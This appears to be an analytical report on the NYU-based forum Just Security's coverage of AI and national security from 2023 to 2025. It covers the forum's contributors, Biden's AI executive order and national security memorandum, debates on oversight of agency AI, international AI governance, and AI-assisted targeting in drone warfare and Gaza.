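# Just Security's coverage of AI and national security, 2023 to 2025

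## What is Just Security, and how did its AI coverage grow after ChatGPT?

Just Security is an online forum on security, democracy, foreign policy and rights. It began publishing in September 2013 and is based at New York University School of Law. Its writers are mostly lawyers, academics, advocates and former officials, and many of its readers seem to have similar backgrounds. It became known for its articles on drone killings, threats to American democracy and, from 2022, the war in Ukraine. Artificial intelligence was a minor topic, covered mainly in connection with weapons. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot introduced AI to a mass public and, within months, brought it to the attention of legislators. In January 2025 the forum set up an initiative for AI and other new technologies.

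### The forum and its editors

*Broadening the Conversation*, a 2022 profile by Michael Orey, gives the fullest history of Just Security. Orey runs public affairs for the law school, so the tone is admiring, but the profile is informative about the founders' aims. They thought that too few kinds of people took part in the American debate on national security. Jameel Jaffer, a civil liberties lawyer and one of the forum's executive editors, told Orey that the debate was "dominated by voices associated with the intelligence agencies, the military, and military contractors". Given that founding concern, the forum was likely to ask who would oversee the agencies that used any new technology, and much of its AI coverage addresses that question.

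Ryan Goodman, a law professor at NYU, co-founded the site and is still one of its two editors-in-chief. An early directory entry, ABA Journal's *Just Security*, lists Steve Vladeck, then a law professor at American University, as the other, and places the forum at NYU's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. The forum moved to the law school's Reiss Center on Law and Security in 2018. Tess Bridgeman, the other current editor-in-chief, became co-editor in 2020. She was deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council under President Obama, and Goodman was special counsel to the Pentagon's general counsel in the same years. The Reiss Center's *Just Security* page describes the forum as editorially independent.

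Analysis articles make up only part of Just Security's output. It also publishes a news digest every weekday, podcasts, symposia, tables of documents, and lists of questions for members of Congress to ask witnesses. The AI coverage used most of these forms. The forum ran a symposium on AI governance in October 2023, tracked technology companies' promises about AI in elections, and gathered short expert reactions to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and, a year later, to his National Security Memorandum on AI. The second round-up appeared one day after the memorandum. The format allows quick publication and leaves room for disagreement, but it gives each contributor little space to argue.

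According to its donation appeal *Meet the Moment*, Just Security has no paywalls, subscriptions or advertisements, and it spends donations, which it receives through the law school, on staff, production and distribution. An earlier holiday appeal said it received "zero corporate, government, or advertising dollars", which is relevant because Just Security covers AI companies, but neither appeal names donors or gives a budget. Authors and editorial board members contribute without pay. Unpaid analysis is easiest for people whose employers already pay them to produce it, and in this field those employers are universities, think tanks and advocacy groups.

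### AI before ChatGPT

Just Security was only a few weeks old when it first covered weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The earliest posts on its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* page report that scientists from 37 countries had called for a ban, and that the 117 parties to a United Nations weapons convention then decided, in November 2013, to hold the first intergovernmental meeting on the subject. By 2015 the site's contributors were disagreeing. An article that May urged the United States to stop "tiptoeing" around killer robots, and one in August suggested that regulation might be smarter than a ban. The page lists twelve posts from 2015 to 2017 and only three from the next three years, so interest had declined well before ChatGPT was released.

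Just Security's AI coverage revived in 2021 with a different focus. Between July and November of that year, Corin Stone wrote five articles on why American intelligence agencies were slow to adopt AI. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site that republished the series, Stone had led the intelligence community's AI initiatives as a deputy director of national intelligence until August 2020, and before that had been executive director of the National Security Agency. The series covered money, culture, budgeting and acquisition, risk, and finally oversight. In the last article, as summarised on Just Security's *AI in the IC* page, Stone called on Congress to adopt more adaptive oversight that would build trust and, eventually, partnership. Stone wanted the agencies to use more AI, while many of the articles published after ChatGPT's release showed more concern about agencies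 using it badly. But the series had already raised the questions of procurement, risk and congressional oversight.

### Counting the growth

Just Security keeps a running catalogue of its AI articles and podcasts, dated and sorted by subject, which this report calls the AI archive. It has 187 dated entries up to 2 November 2026. Two entries have the wrong year, with the podcast on the Paris AI summit of February 2025 dated 2024 and an item from March 2024 dated "224". The table also shows how many entries involve the two most frequent AI contributors of 2023 to 2025: Brianna Rosen, who became Just Security's director for AI, and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a civil liberties and democracy institute also at NYU's law school.

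| Year | Entries in the AI archive | Involving Rosen | Involving Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | 23 | 3 | 4 |
| 2024 | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| 2025 | 38 | 7 | 1 |
| 2026 (to 2 November) | 76 | 0 | 2 |

Just Security's AI coverage more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, but low output in 2022 exaggerates the growth. Coverage in 2023 was not quite double that of 2021, which included Stone's series. It grew moderately over the next two years, then doubled in 2026.

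The archive is a selection, and its compilers missed some articles, including one from September 2020 on the deadlock over autonomous weapons. They also missed two from spring 2023, one on the first REAIM summit (a series of meetings on responsible military AI) and one on a possible weapons treaty. Adding these three would not change the pattern of growth.

A second measure is the total that the site displays for its AI category. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page listed 89 articles in late April 2025, 111 by late 2025 and 206 by October 2026. That is an increase of 22 in roughly the first six months and 95 in roughly the next twelve. The order of the listing also allows an estimate by year, with 67 articles from before 2025, about 45 from 2025 and about 94 from 2026. The two measures give different figures, but both show the steepest growth in the most recent period. A broader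 AI tag on the site covers 393 articles, but it is of little use for counting because its listing for 2018 and 2019 consists largely of pieces on Russian disinformation and social media.

AI makes up a small share of what Just Security publishes. Its *Recent Articles* page showed 13,815 items in September 2026, including daily news digests, and the AI category amounts to about 1.5 per cent of that total.

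ChatGPT affected Just Security's AI coverage mainly by prompting governments to act, and the forum wrote when they did. Although ChatGPT was already famous in the first half of 2023, the archive has only three entries from that year before the last week of June, two of them about war and weapons. Then Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, announced a framework for AI legislation, and three articles appeared in three days. That July, Patel and Ivey Dyson wrote in a piece on Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* listing that Congress was "racing to catch up". Fifteen of the year's 23 entries date from October to December, the months of the symposium, Biden's order and the first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England. The pattern recurred in 2025, when 17 of 38 entries appeared between January and March, as one administration replaced another and the Chinese company DeepSeek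 startled the American industry. July, the month of President Trump's AI Action Plan, has six entries, and November has none.

The same is true of the surge in 2026. Nine of that year's titles refer to the AI company Anthropic or its models, which were the subject of a dispute with the Pentagon and then of an export-control directive. Executive power and statutory authority are the forum's oldest subjects, and AI had begun to raise many questions about them.

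### Rosen and the AIET Initiative

Brianna Rosen began writing about AI after working on drone warfare. Rosen spent a decade as a civil servant, including time at the White House National Security Council and in the Vice President's office under Obama, then went to the University of Oxford for a doctorate and worked there at the Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC). Just Security announced Rosen's appointment as a senior fellow in November 2021, the same week it published Rosen's article on the American way of fighting from "over the horizon". ELAC's list of Rosen's publications for the next two years covers Syria, Iran, Ukraine, leaked documents and civilian deaths from drone strikes. The first title on the list to mention AI, dated 3 October 2023, is also about drones. Two weeks later Rosen introduced the governance symposium. Within the month Rosen was also organising an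 Oxford panel on the coming AI safety summit, according to OxTalks, the university's events calendar.

On 6 January 2025 Just Security announced its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative (AIET Initiative), with Rosen as first director. The initiative was to analyse how fast-moving technology affected security, democracy, foreign policy and rights, and to get technologists and policymakers talking to each other. To encourage those conversations, Just Security promised a high-level speaker series with Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. In October 2025 Rosen appeared at the school with Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security and a former Pentagon official. But OxTalks lists the event in the seminar series of the Oxford Programme for Cyber and Technology Policy, which Rosen also helped to run, and it is hard to tell whether this was the promised series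 under another name.

The archive grew by 38 entries in the initiative's first year, against 32 the year before, but a change of president would probably have produced that rise of about a fifth on its own. Rosen's own contribution rose to seven entries, four of them podcasts. Rosen's true figures are a little higher, because the archive credits the 2024 round-up on the National Security Memorandum to the forum as a whole, while ELAC's list credits it to Rosen. Entries doubled in 2026, and none of them are under Rosen's name, although the site did publish a March article by Rosen and Teddy Nemeroff on the administration's cyber strategy.

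By then Rosen had another job. In March 2026, IAPS's *Brianna Rosen* page listed Rosen as research director for frontier security at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and described the fellowship and directorship at Just Security in the past tense. The Blavatnik School of Government still listed both as current in May, on a page that also included Rosen's new papers for the institute, probably because the school had updated the publications but not the biography. In July 2026, Just Security's *Brianna Rosen* page used the title of executive editor. This is consistent with Rosen having left the staff, because, as Orey explains, regular contributors with posts elsewhere hold that title. Just Security still had a position devoted to the subject in September 2026, when its *Masthead* listed a junior fellow for emerging technology and AI.

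### Who wrote, and who read

Of the 93 archive entries from 2023 to 2025, Rosen contributed to 14, Patel to nine, and Justin Hendrix and Keegan McBride to five each. The archive doesn't list affiliations, but Patel and colleagues at the Brennan Center together contributed to about as many entries as Rosen, mostly on surveillance, the Department of Homeland Security and exemptions for national security agencies. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union co-wrote three of these with Patel. Hendrix edits Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy, and the two outlets sometimes ran the same article.

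McBride, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, took the opposite view in "Regulation is Not Enough" (2023) and "Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race" (2024). Think-tank researchers became more prominent as the subject shifted towards chips and China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace appears four times, all in 2025.

Some of the forum's contributors had worked for the Biden administration, whose policies it was assessing. Ashley Deeks, who wrote on secrecy and military AI in August 2024, had been a deputy legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council. Joshua Geltzer, who had also been a lawyer there, took part in three pieces on Trump's AI policy in 2025. He had been an executive editor of the forum in 2020, according to Just Security. Contributors also included some of the Biden administration's more persistent critics from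 civil liberties groups. None of the most frequent authors worked for an AI company.

Evidence of readership is thin and mostly comes from people friendly to the forum. Orey reports that it had 108,000 Twitter followers in 2022 and cites Goodman's statement that members of Congress had drawn on the site's work in questioning the executive branch. In one documented case, an article on plea deals at Guantánamo informed a letter from the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee to the Secretary of Defense, according to Just Security's *Community Spotlight*, a page of news about its editors and authors. No similar case has turned up for an AI article. The page's one AI item is about Rosen chairing a panel at a Qatar-UK symposium in London, and a later edition lists television interviews, prizes and fellowships, none of them for work on AI. Just Security would presumably have mentioned a senator's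 letter on AI too. However, staff who read an article before a hearing seldom leave a record of it, and the AI pieces may have had such readers.

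## What did its writers make of Biden's AI order and national security memorandum?

Just Security's writers mostly welcomed both documents. Their most persistent complaint was that the rules left national security agencies to supervise themselves, a point Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey developed over a year. Before Biden acted, the writers had debated where Congress should start.

### What to regulate first

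In June 2023 Senator Schumer proposed a series of "Insight Forums" where experts would help the Senate design AI legislation. Justin Hendrix and Paul M. Barrett, deputy director of the Center for Business and Human Rights at NYU's business school, thought most of the necessary work was more ordinary. In Just Security's *To Legislate on AI, Schumer Should Start with the Basics*, they argued that the government should first apply existing consumer protection, competition and privacy law to AI companies. They wanted more money and a sharper mandate for the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency. Congress also already had a federal privacy bill, which Schumer had reportedly refused to bring to a vote the year before. They warned Schumer about whom he invited to the forums, because technology executives who called for regulation in public often opposed the details in private.

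A month later, Patel and Ivey Dyson counted seven congressional committees that had already held hearings on AI that year in *The Perils and Promise of AI Regulation* (2023). The hearings produced little. In September, Patel and Melanie Geller pointed out in Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation* that nobody had reintroduced the two main privacy bills, and that many observers thought chief executives had dominated the first forum. Schumer had asked those present whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand, according to the Brennan Center's reprint of the article, *Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*. That agreement was too general to commit anyone to a bill, roughly as Hendrix and Barrett had predicted.

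Michael Depp, in Just Security's *Weighing the Risks*, argued against choosing between AI's present harms and its future dangers. That spring the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in work on the most advanced systems, and the Distributed AI Research Institute had answered that the urgent problem was AI companies' current exploitative practices. Depp sorted the dangers by who could address them. Governments already had tools for dealing with bias, privacy violations and the exploitation of workers. Deepfakes and mass unemployment were harder to plan for, since planners who had once worried about truck drivers now had to worry about artists. Loss of control over powerful systems was mainly a problem for researchers and companies, with governments funding research and setting limits. Because the work fell to different people, Depp argued, it could all proceed at once. That may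 be true of engineers and regulators, but it is less true of Congress, which has limited time for any subject and had passed no comprehensive AI law when Biden acted in October.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained large new models and to report the safety measures they took. The order, published as the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines the models of most concern as "dual-use foundation models". These have at least tens of billions of parameters (numerical values learned in training) and perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling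 powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

The order gave its longest list of tasks to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Hendrix went through them two days later in Just Security's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Gives Sweeping Mandate to DHS*. The department had to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure, set up an AI safety and security board, and run a pilot project with the Pentagon that used AI to find and fix vulnerabilities. It also had to report to the president on AI and weapons of mass destruction, test the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and ease immigration for AI experts. Hendrix doubted that the department was ready to lead, given its record on surveillance and reports that a facial recognition app it had deployed failed for Black users. ABA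 Journal took the headline of its own article, *Biden's executive order on AI has 'extensive to-do list' for Homeland Security*, from Hendrix's piece.

The White House Office of Management and Budget published a draft memo on the government's own use of AI just after the order and a final version in March 2024. The military and intelligence agencies were to have separate rules. The law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* (2024) explains that Section 4.8 of the order called for a memorandum to guide these agencies' adoption of AI. The memorandum came almost a year after the order.

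### Five reactions in November 2023

In Just Security's *Experts React* (2023), the forum's first round-up on Biden's AI policy, Barrett liked the order's ambition and praised the administration for not repeating Washington's mistake with social media, when officials had accepted the industry's account of itself for a decade. But Barrett criticized the order for addressing almost every imaginable risk without ranking them. Barrett wanted deepfakes, political misinformation and fraud to come before "more speculative concerns about existential threats", and argued that rules for present harms would also be the best preparation for later ones.

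This is a reasonable view of priorities, but it leaves out the risk of AI helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which was a large part of the order. That risk fell between present harms on the scale of fraud and threats to humanity's survival. It has since become more important, and in May 2026 Just Security ran an article on Anthropic's Mythos model titled "Too Dangerous to Deploy".

Hendrix called the document "primarily a national security order" and said watermarks and detection tools would not reliably address synthetic media at scale. Julie Owono, who ran the digital rights group Internet Sans Frontières and sat on Meta's Oversight Board, responded most favorably. Owono thought regulators were for once keeping up with technology, though the administration had given civil society too small a part in designing solutions.

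The draft OMB memo required every agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer. Bishop Garrison of George Mason University's National Security Institute, whose comments Just Security added after first publication, expected turf disputes between these officers and offices that already had authority to oversee the same programmes. Garrison also thought the White House should have released guidance for national security agencies alongside the civilian guidance, or even before it, redacted if necessary. The Pentagon was then racing to build swarms of autonomous drones, and the delay implied that security needs might outrank the rights the order was supposed to protect.

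Barrett and Garrison warned that a later president could reverse an executive order, as Trump did on his first day back in office. Barrett added that an order lacked the reach and enforcement power of a statute, and wanted the White House to press Congress for laws on privacy, transparency and competition.

### The case against the carve-out

In the round-up, Patel focused on the order's exemption for national security systems and for military and intelligence uses, saying it created "huge loopholes". Patel accepted that secret programmes might need different procedures, but thought the order could at least have applied its principles to them. Patel also said that nobody outside government could tell which systems were exempt. An official had pointed to a statutory definition covering intelligence, codebreaking, military command and weapons, but other systems could gain the same status by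 statute or executive order.

In December Patel and Toomey gave their reasons for this complaint in *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*. They had just taken part in the Senate's forum on national security, where most of the executives and former officials wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly. They pointed out that "national security" covers a good deal of domestic work. DHS used secret algorithms to score travellers for risk, and had signed a $3.4 million contract for software to assess social media accounts for "pro-terrorist" sympathies. The FBI used facial recognition to identify suspects. These programmes affected people in the United States in much the same way as civilian policing or benefits systems did, so Patel and Toomey saw no reason to exempt the programmes from the same basic tests.

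The agencies' records gave little reason to trust them to supervise themselves. In 2017 the DHS inspector general found that five pilot programmes for monitoring social media had failed to measure whether they worked. During the racial justice protests of 2020 the department compiled dossiers on protesters and journalists. The article also cites six reported false arrests of Black people after facial recognition errors. Those cases involved police, so they are evidence about the technology but only indirectly about national security agencies. Patel and Toomey concluded that one set of minimum standards should apply to the whole government, with narrow and public exceptions, and that Congress should create an independent overseer.

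In April 2024, after the final OMB memo had confirmed the exemption for national security systems, Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* asked the administration for four things in the coming national security memorandum: clear criteria for what counts as a national security system, inventories of all such systems, declassification reviews of the main documents about them, and better public reporting. It argued that secrecy need not be total, because since the Snowden leaks officials had released many opinions of the secret court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance, with operational details blacked out. It also argued that existing disclosure rules were not enough. The FBI, for example, used AI to score tips from the public, but its published privacy assessment of that system didn't mention AI.

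Disclosure helps only if someone can act on it. The courts were a weak option because people seldom learn that an agency has used secret information against them, and those who sue often face claims of secrecy. In *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, Patel and Toomey therefore proposed building on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-member body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The board can see classified material, and it had made the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records much easier for the public to understand. Congress could extend its powers to all national security AI or create a new body like it.

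Patel and Toomey acknowledged that the board they used as a model was weak. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million, compared with $214.9 million for the DHS inspector general. It had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programmes since 2007. Only the chair worked full time, and vacancies had often left the board without a quorum. They asked for an overseer with full-time members, technical staff, access to training data and models, and the power to recommend that an agency stop using a system. Because it could still only make recommendations, its influence would depend on publicity and on agencies' willingness to listen. A president or Senate could also disable it by leaving seats empty.

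### The double black box

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box* (August 2024), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, explained why the problem was likely to get worse. Deeks calls national security decision-making a black box because classification hides it from the public, Congress has too few expert staff, and courts usually defer to the president. Many AI systems are also black boxes, since even their programmers generally can't see why they produce a given result. Using such a system in a secret operation creates a "double black box", in which outsiders can't see what officials decided and the officials may not fully understand the recommendation they relied on.

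Ordinary oversight tasks then become harder. An inspector checking whether a strike was lawful must also ask whether the targeting software was fit for that use. If the software made the error, the inspector must decide whether to blame the operator, the commander or the supplier. Deeks argued, without assuming bad faith, that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, which outsiders with different aims can help to correct.

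Deeks wanted Congress to pass a statute on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the law governing covert action, or at least to require reports on how agencies used such AI. With or without a statute, Deeks thought the executive branch should set up a process for several agencies to review risky tools together, as Obama and Biden had done for targeted killings. Deeks also looked for help from less obvious sources, including allies, state governments and technology companies, which know some of the government's secrets and have something it needs.

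This is a looser remedy than the one Patel and Toomey proposed, and some of it needs no new law. It also relies on actors with their own interests. An ally may choose to keep receiving intelligence rather than object, and a company may choose to keep its contract. In its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, according to Just Security. Deeks developed the argument in a book, which Patel (2025) reviewed for the national security law site Lawfare in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*.

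### How the memorandum and its framework work

The NSM of 24 October 2024 was meant to get agencies to adopt AI and to control how they used it. It directed them to buy the most powerful AI systems for work such as cybersecurity, counterintelligence and military logistics, according to Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024). Most of the detailed rules are in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework covers every federal use of AI that the OMB memo doesn't, so on paper it closed the gap that Patel and Toomey had complained of. According to a footnote, the framework gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

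The framework prohibits nine kinds of use. Agencies may not use AI to make the final decision on a person's immigration status, to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone, or to remove human involvement from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Several bans have qualifications. For example, agencies may use AI to infer people's emotions only for "a lawful and justified reason".

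The framework places "high-impact" uses below the banned ones. In these uses, the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger security, rights, safety or democratic values. The framework presumes a use is high-impact if it strongly influences certain activities, such as tracking people in real time by biometrics alone or labelling someone a suspected terrorist. The agency must assess the system's risks in writing, test it in realistic conditions, check it for bias, train its operators and keep monitoring it. If the benefits don't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency should not use the system. A separate Pentagon directive covers autonomous weapons.

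A Chief AI Officer can waive any of these safeguards for up to a year and can renew the waiver. According to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), a plain-text copy of the framework in a database of AI laws and policies, the officer must find in writing that a safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would unacceptably impede critical operations, or would do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The national security adviser must be told of the waiver within three days, but only the total number of waivers is made public. The framework also gives the Chief AI Officer the job of finding new uses for AI and suggests the officer as a possible independent evaluator of systems, so the same person could promote a system, evaluate it and waive its safeguards.

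The ban that attracted most criticism forbids agencies to profile, target or track people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights such as free speech. Suppose that an intelligence office uses AI to scan social media and flags the organiser of a protest. The ban applies if the posts are the only reason, but not if an analyst adds that the organiser recently travelled abroad or once attended a march where someone broke a window. In Just Security's second round-up, Patel observed that agencies can typically find some such factor, and Toomey wrote that the FBI and DHS had long got round similar limits with reasons "however vague or unfounded". Even without the ban, the office's system would probably count as high-impact, so the safeguards would apply unless the Chief AI Officer waived them.

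The drafters had some reason for the word. Without it, an agency could not consider a suspect's public praise for an armed group alongside evidence that the suspect was buying explosives. A narrower draft might have required the other evidence to justify the targeting by itself. That would have allowed the explosives investigation but kept an agency from using the travel or the broken window as a pretext.

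Set against what Just Security's writers had asked for earlier in 2024, the result was mixed.

| Proposal | Made by | What the NSM and framework provided |
|---|---|---|
| Clear criteria for a national security system | Patel and Toomey | A reference to the existing statutory definition |
| Inventories of all national security AI, with information for the public | Patel and Toomey | A yearly inventory of high-impact uses, sent to the national security adviser |
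| An independent overseer | Patel and Toomey | Oversight by officials and boards inside the agencies |
| Joint review of high-risk systems by several agencies | Deeks | Review by each agency of its own systems |
| Reports to Congress on national security AI | Deeks | No general duty, but details of waivers in existing civil liberties reports |

### Nine reactions in October 2024

Rosen called the national security memorandum "a watershed moment" because it replaced a patchwork of agency rules with one policy, but thought its waivers weakened it. If the intelligence community ran the waiver process and ended up "grading its own homework", Rosen argued, whistleblower protections could not substitute for an outside board. Deeks gave the administration "significant credit" but noted that agencies had to report to the national security adviser or the president, but not to Congress.

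Deeks and Rosen both seem to have written before studying the framework. Deeks offered advice to "those developing" it, and Rosen described what it would contain, but the White House had already released a first version with the memorandum, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The framework would have qualified Deeks's point a little, because it requires civil liberties officers to describe every waiver in reports that go to Congress and the PCLOB under a 2007 law. Patel did mention these reports but expected little from them, because agencies had often sanitised earlier ones.

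Toomey was the harshest of the nine writers, and the framework's text supports one of the complaints, about notice and redress. It requires agencies to notify federal employees when AI has contributed to a decision against them, such as the loss of access to classified information, and to offer an appeal where practicable. The minimum safeguards for other high-impact uses contain no such rule, so a traveller placed on a watchlist with an algorithm's help may never find out.

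Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped to write the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was more hopeful. Venkatasubramanian acknowledged that the Blueprint had its own exception for national security, and answered "kind of, maybe" to the question of whether the memorandum contained meaningful restrictions. Venkatasubramanian thought putting the rules in a framework that officials could easily update was a good tactic. Officials could also easily weaken such a framework. Hendrix counted 45 uses of the word "safety" in the memorandum and suspected that they distracted readers from its purpose of building AI into every part of the security state with the help of a few companies that the government did not control. Thompson Chengeta, a professor of international law, wanted binding treaties instead of the voluntary norms that the memorandum relied on,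 such as the American-led Political Declaration on military AI.

Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses might restrict valuable work while China observed no such limits, and he wanted officials to keep reviewing the lists. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, approved of the measures to protect America's lead. But he thought the memorandum focused too much on frontier models, the largest and most expensive systems, when many of the most useful military applications so far had little to do with them. He also complained that Washington talked to developing countries about norms while China offered them skills and infrastructure.

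Pugh and Drexel read the documents more as the defence press did. Breaking Defense (2024) concluded that the policy regulated sensitive uses of AI without slowing the US in its race with China. It presented the waiver procedure as a constraint because a designated official had to grant each waiver in writing and review it every year. Rosen and Patel asked who outside the agency would check that official. Just Security's round-up was most useful on oversight questions like this, and had much less on whether the agencies could buy, test and run the systems they were supposed to adopt.

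Patel and Pugh, who agreed on little else, both doubted that the policy would last. Pugh noted that some people were already calling for a Republican administration to repeal Biden's measures, and Patel wrote that nobody could be certain the documents would remain in force under a new president. The timetable was another reason for doubt, because agencies had 180 days to begin following the minimum safeguards, and that deadline fell on 22 April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

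## What did it argue about AI summits, international rules and AI in war?

Just Security's writers mostly agreed that governments were not setting international rules fast enough to keep up with AI, but disagreed about whether new treaties would help. They wrote much more about AI in war than about AI summits.

### Two series of summits

Two series of international AI summits began in 2023, and they are easy to confuse because both have met in Seoul. The general summits concentrate on civilian AI. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where delegations from 28 countries pledged to cooperate on AI's risks, according to OODA Loop, a technology and security site. South Korea hosted the next in May 2024 and France the third in February 2025. The REAIM summits, which are about military AI, met in The Hague in February 2023, in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain,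 in February 2026. Kenya plans to host a fourth in April 2027, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*.

Just Security's AI archive lists no article devoted to the Bletchley summit or the May 2024 Seoul summit. The archive is incomplete, so the forum may have published some. A February 2024 podcast, for example, mentioned Bletchley in passing among the previous year's attempts at regulation. Biden's executive order appeared two days before Bletchley opened and probably drew most of the forum's attention, since its contributors tend to know American law best. The archive does list three items on the September 2024 REAIM summit.

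### The symposium on AI governance

Just Security's symposium began two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In *Introduction to Symposium Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Rosen focused the symposium on "AI power", meaning AI's potential to shape people's prospects, options and attitudes. A few countries and companies controlled the hardware and data needed for advanced models, and Rosen worried that they also dominated the debate about AI rules. The contributors were to consider who could properly exercise this power and under what legal limits.

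In Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, gave three reasons why years of published principles had led to so little regulation. First, companies had taken over research as well as products. Universities released most machine learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Second, most governments feared that strict rules would drive innovation abroad. Third, international institutions were bad at solving shared problems, as climate change had shown. The "tragedy" was that those with the most leverage over AI had the least interest in regulating it, and the people who most wanted regulation had little leverage.

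Chesterman proposed an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology if they promise not to make weapons, but admitted that the comparison was weak. Nuclear programmes use specific materials and are hard to hide, while "AI" is a vague term for software with countless uses. International organisations also rarely give companies a seat, so governments would have to let them in or break them up, and only China had managed to break them up. The nuclear agency's founders had seen Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Chesterman suspected that governments might not act on AI until after a first emergency. The proposal is less convincing than the account of its obstacles, because an agency would need the consent of the same governments that preferred to wait.

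The international lawyers Talita de Souza Dias and Rashmin Sagoo were less interested in new institutions. Their January 2024 article, *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, the fifth in Just Security's symposium, argued that existing international law already covered much of what states do with AI. The International Court of Justice had affirmed that the law of armed conflict applies to all weapons, whatever their technology. The rule against intervening in another country's affairs also applies when a government uses AI to disrupt an election there.

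They therefore thought an AI treaty was "not a given". Negotiations would be slow, and governments seeking consensus might agree to weaker standards than they already had. Dias and Sagoo wanted states first to work out how existing rules applied and where they left gaps, as lawyers had begun to do for cyber operations. They acknowledged that international law has few means of enforcement. It also does less to control companies, which they said have a "social responsibility" to respect human rights, and this is a serious limitation if Chesterman was right about where the power lies.

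### Drones and Gaza

Rosen's first article on AI in war, *AI and the Future of Drone Warfare*, appeared in October 2023, a month after the Pentagon promoted Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The article focuses more on software that sorts intelligence and drone footage into lists of targets for people to approve than on robots acting alone. If a strike based on such a list kills the wrong person, several agencies may have contributed, each with its own data and classified tools, and nobody may fully understand what the software did. Officials would then be unable to explain the death, and could blame the machine. Ten months later, Deeks described much the same problem and called it the "double black box".

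Rosen made four recommendations. The United States should have one government-wide policy on AI in drone warfare, because the Pentagon's rules did not necessarily cover the intelligence agencies. Two authorised people should take part in every drone operation, as they did in handling nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Drones should strike within seconds or minutes of human approval, and should never autonomously hunt people on a pre-approved list. Agencies should also audit their AI regularly, brief Congress on the results and publish a redacted version. The NSM partly met the first recommendation a year later, though not for autonomous weapons.

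In December 2023, two months into the war in Gaza, Rosen argued in Just Security's *Unhuman Killings* that AI might partly explain why Israeli strikes were killing so many civilians. Israel had run out of known targets in earlier wars, but according to the article, an AI system called Gospel helped to remove that limit. Officers had less time to check each target because there were more of them and the pace was faster. People under pressure also tend to accept what a computer recommends, so a human could approve every strike without exercising much judgement.

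Some of the best evidence for this came from the Israeli military, which said on its website that Gospel produced targets "at a fast pace" and that its "target factory" had completed more than 12,000 in 27 days. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, had said that an AI system generated 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting, compared with 50 a year in the past. Rosen also used press reports and a 2021 report from JINSA, an American think tank. JINSA found that the military had not kept records of the targets its analysts rejected, so it had no examples to teach the algorithms what not to target. Rosen also cited an estimate by the scholar Yagil Levy that civilians made up more than 60 per cent of the dead, compared with 30 to 40 per cent in Israel's campaigns since 2012.

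This is good evidence that AI helped Israel find more targets faster, but it doesn't show how many civilians died as a result. Rosen acknowledged other possible causes of the deaths, including Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians, looser Israeli targeting rules, and the use of large or unguided bombs. The most useful facts, such as the system's error rate and the time officers spent on each target, were secret, and Rosen ended the article with 12 questions asking for them. Rosen's claim that a "doomsday scenario of killer algorithms" was already unfolding went further than the evidence.

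+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported on Gospel and later on Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. The Israeli military said both times that +972 had exaggerated the tools' role and impact, according to Responsible Statecraft, an American foreign policy magazine. For Gospel, at least, that reply is hard to reconcile with the military's own boast about its target factory. Outsiders could not settle the dispute. In Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides*, an interview from March 2024, Rosen was still pointing to gaps in what the public knew.

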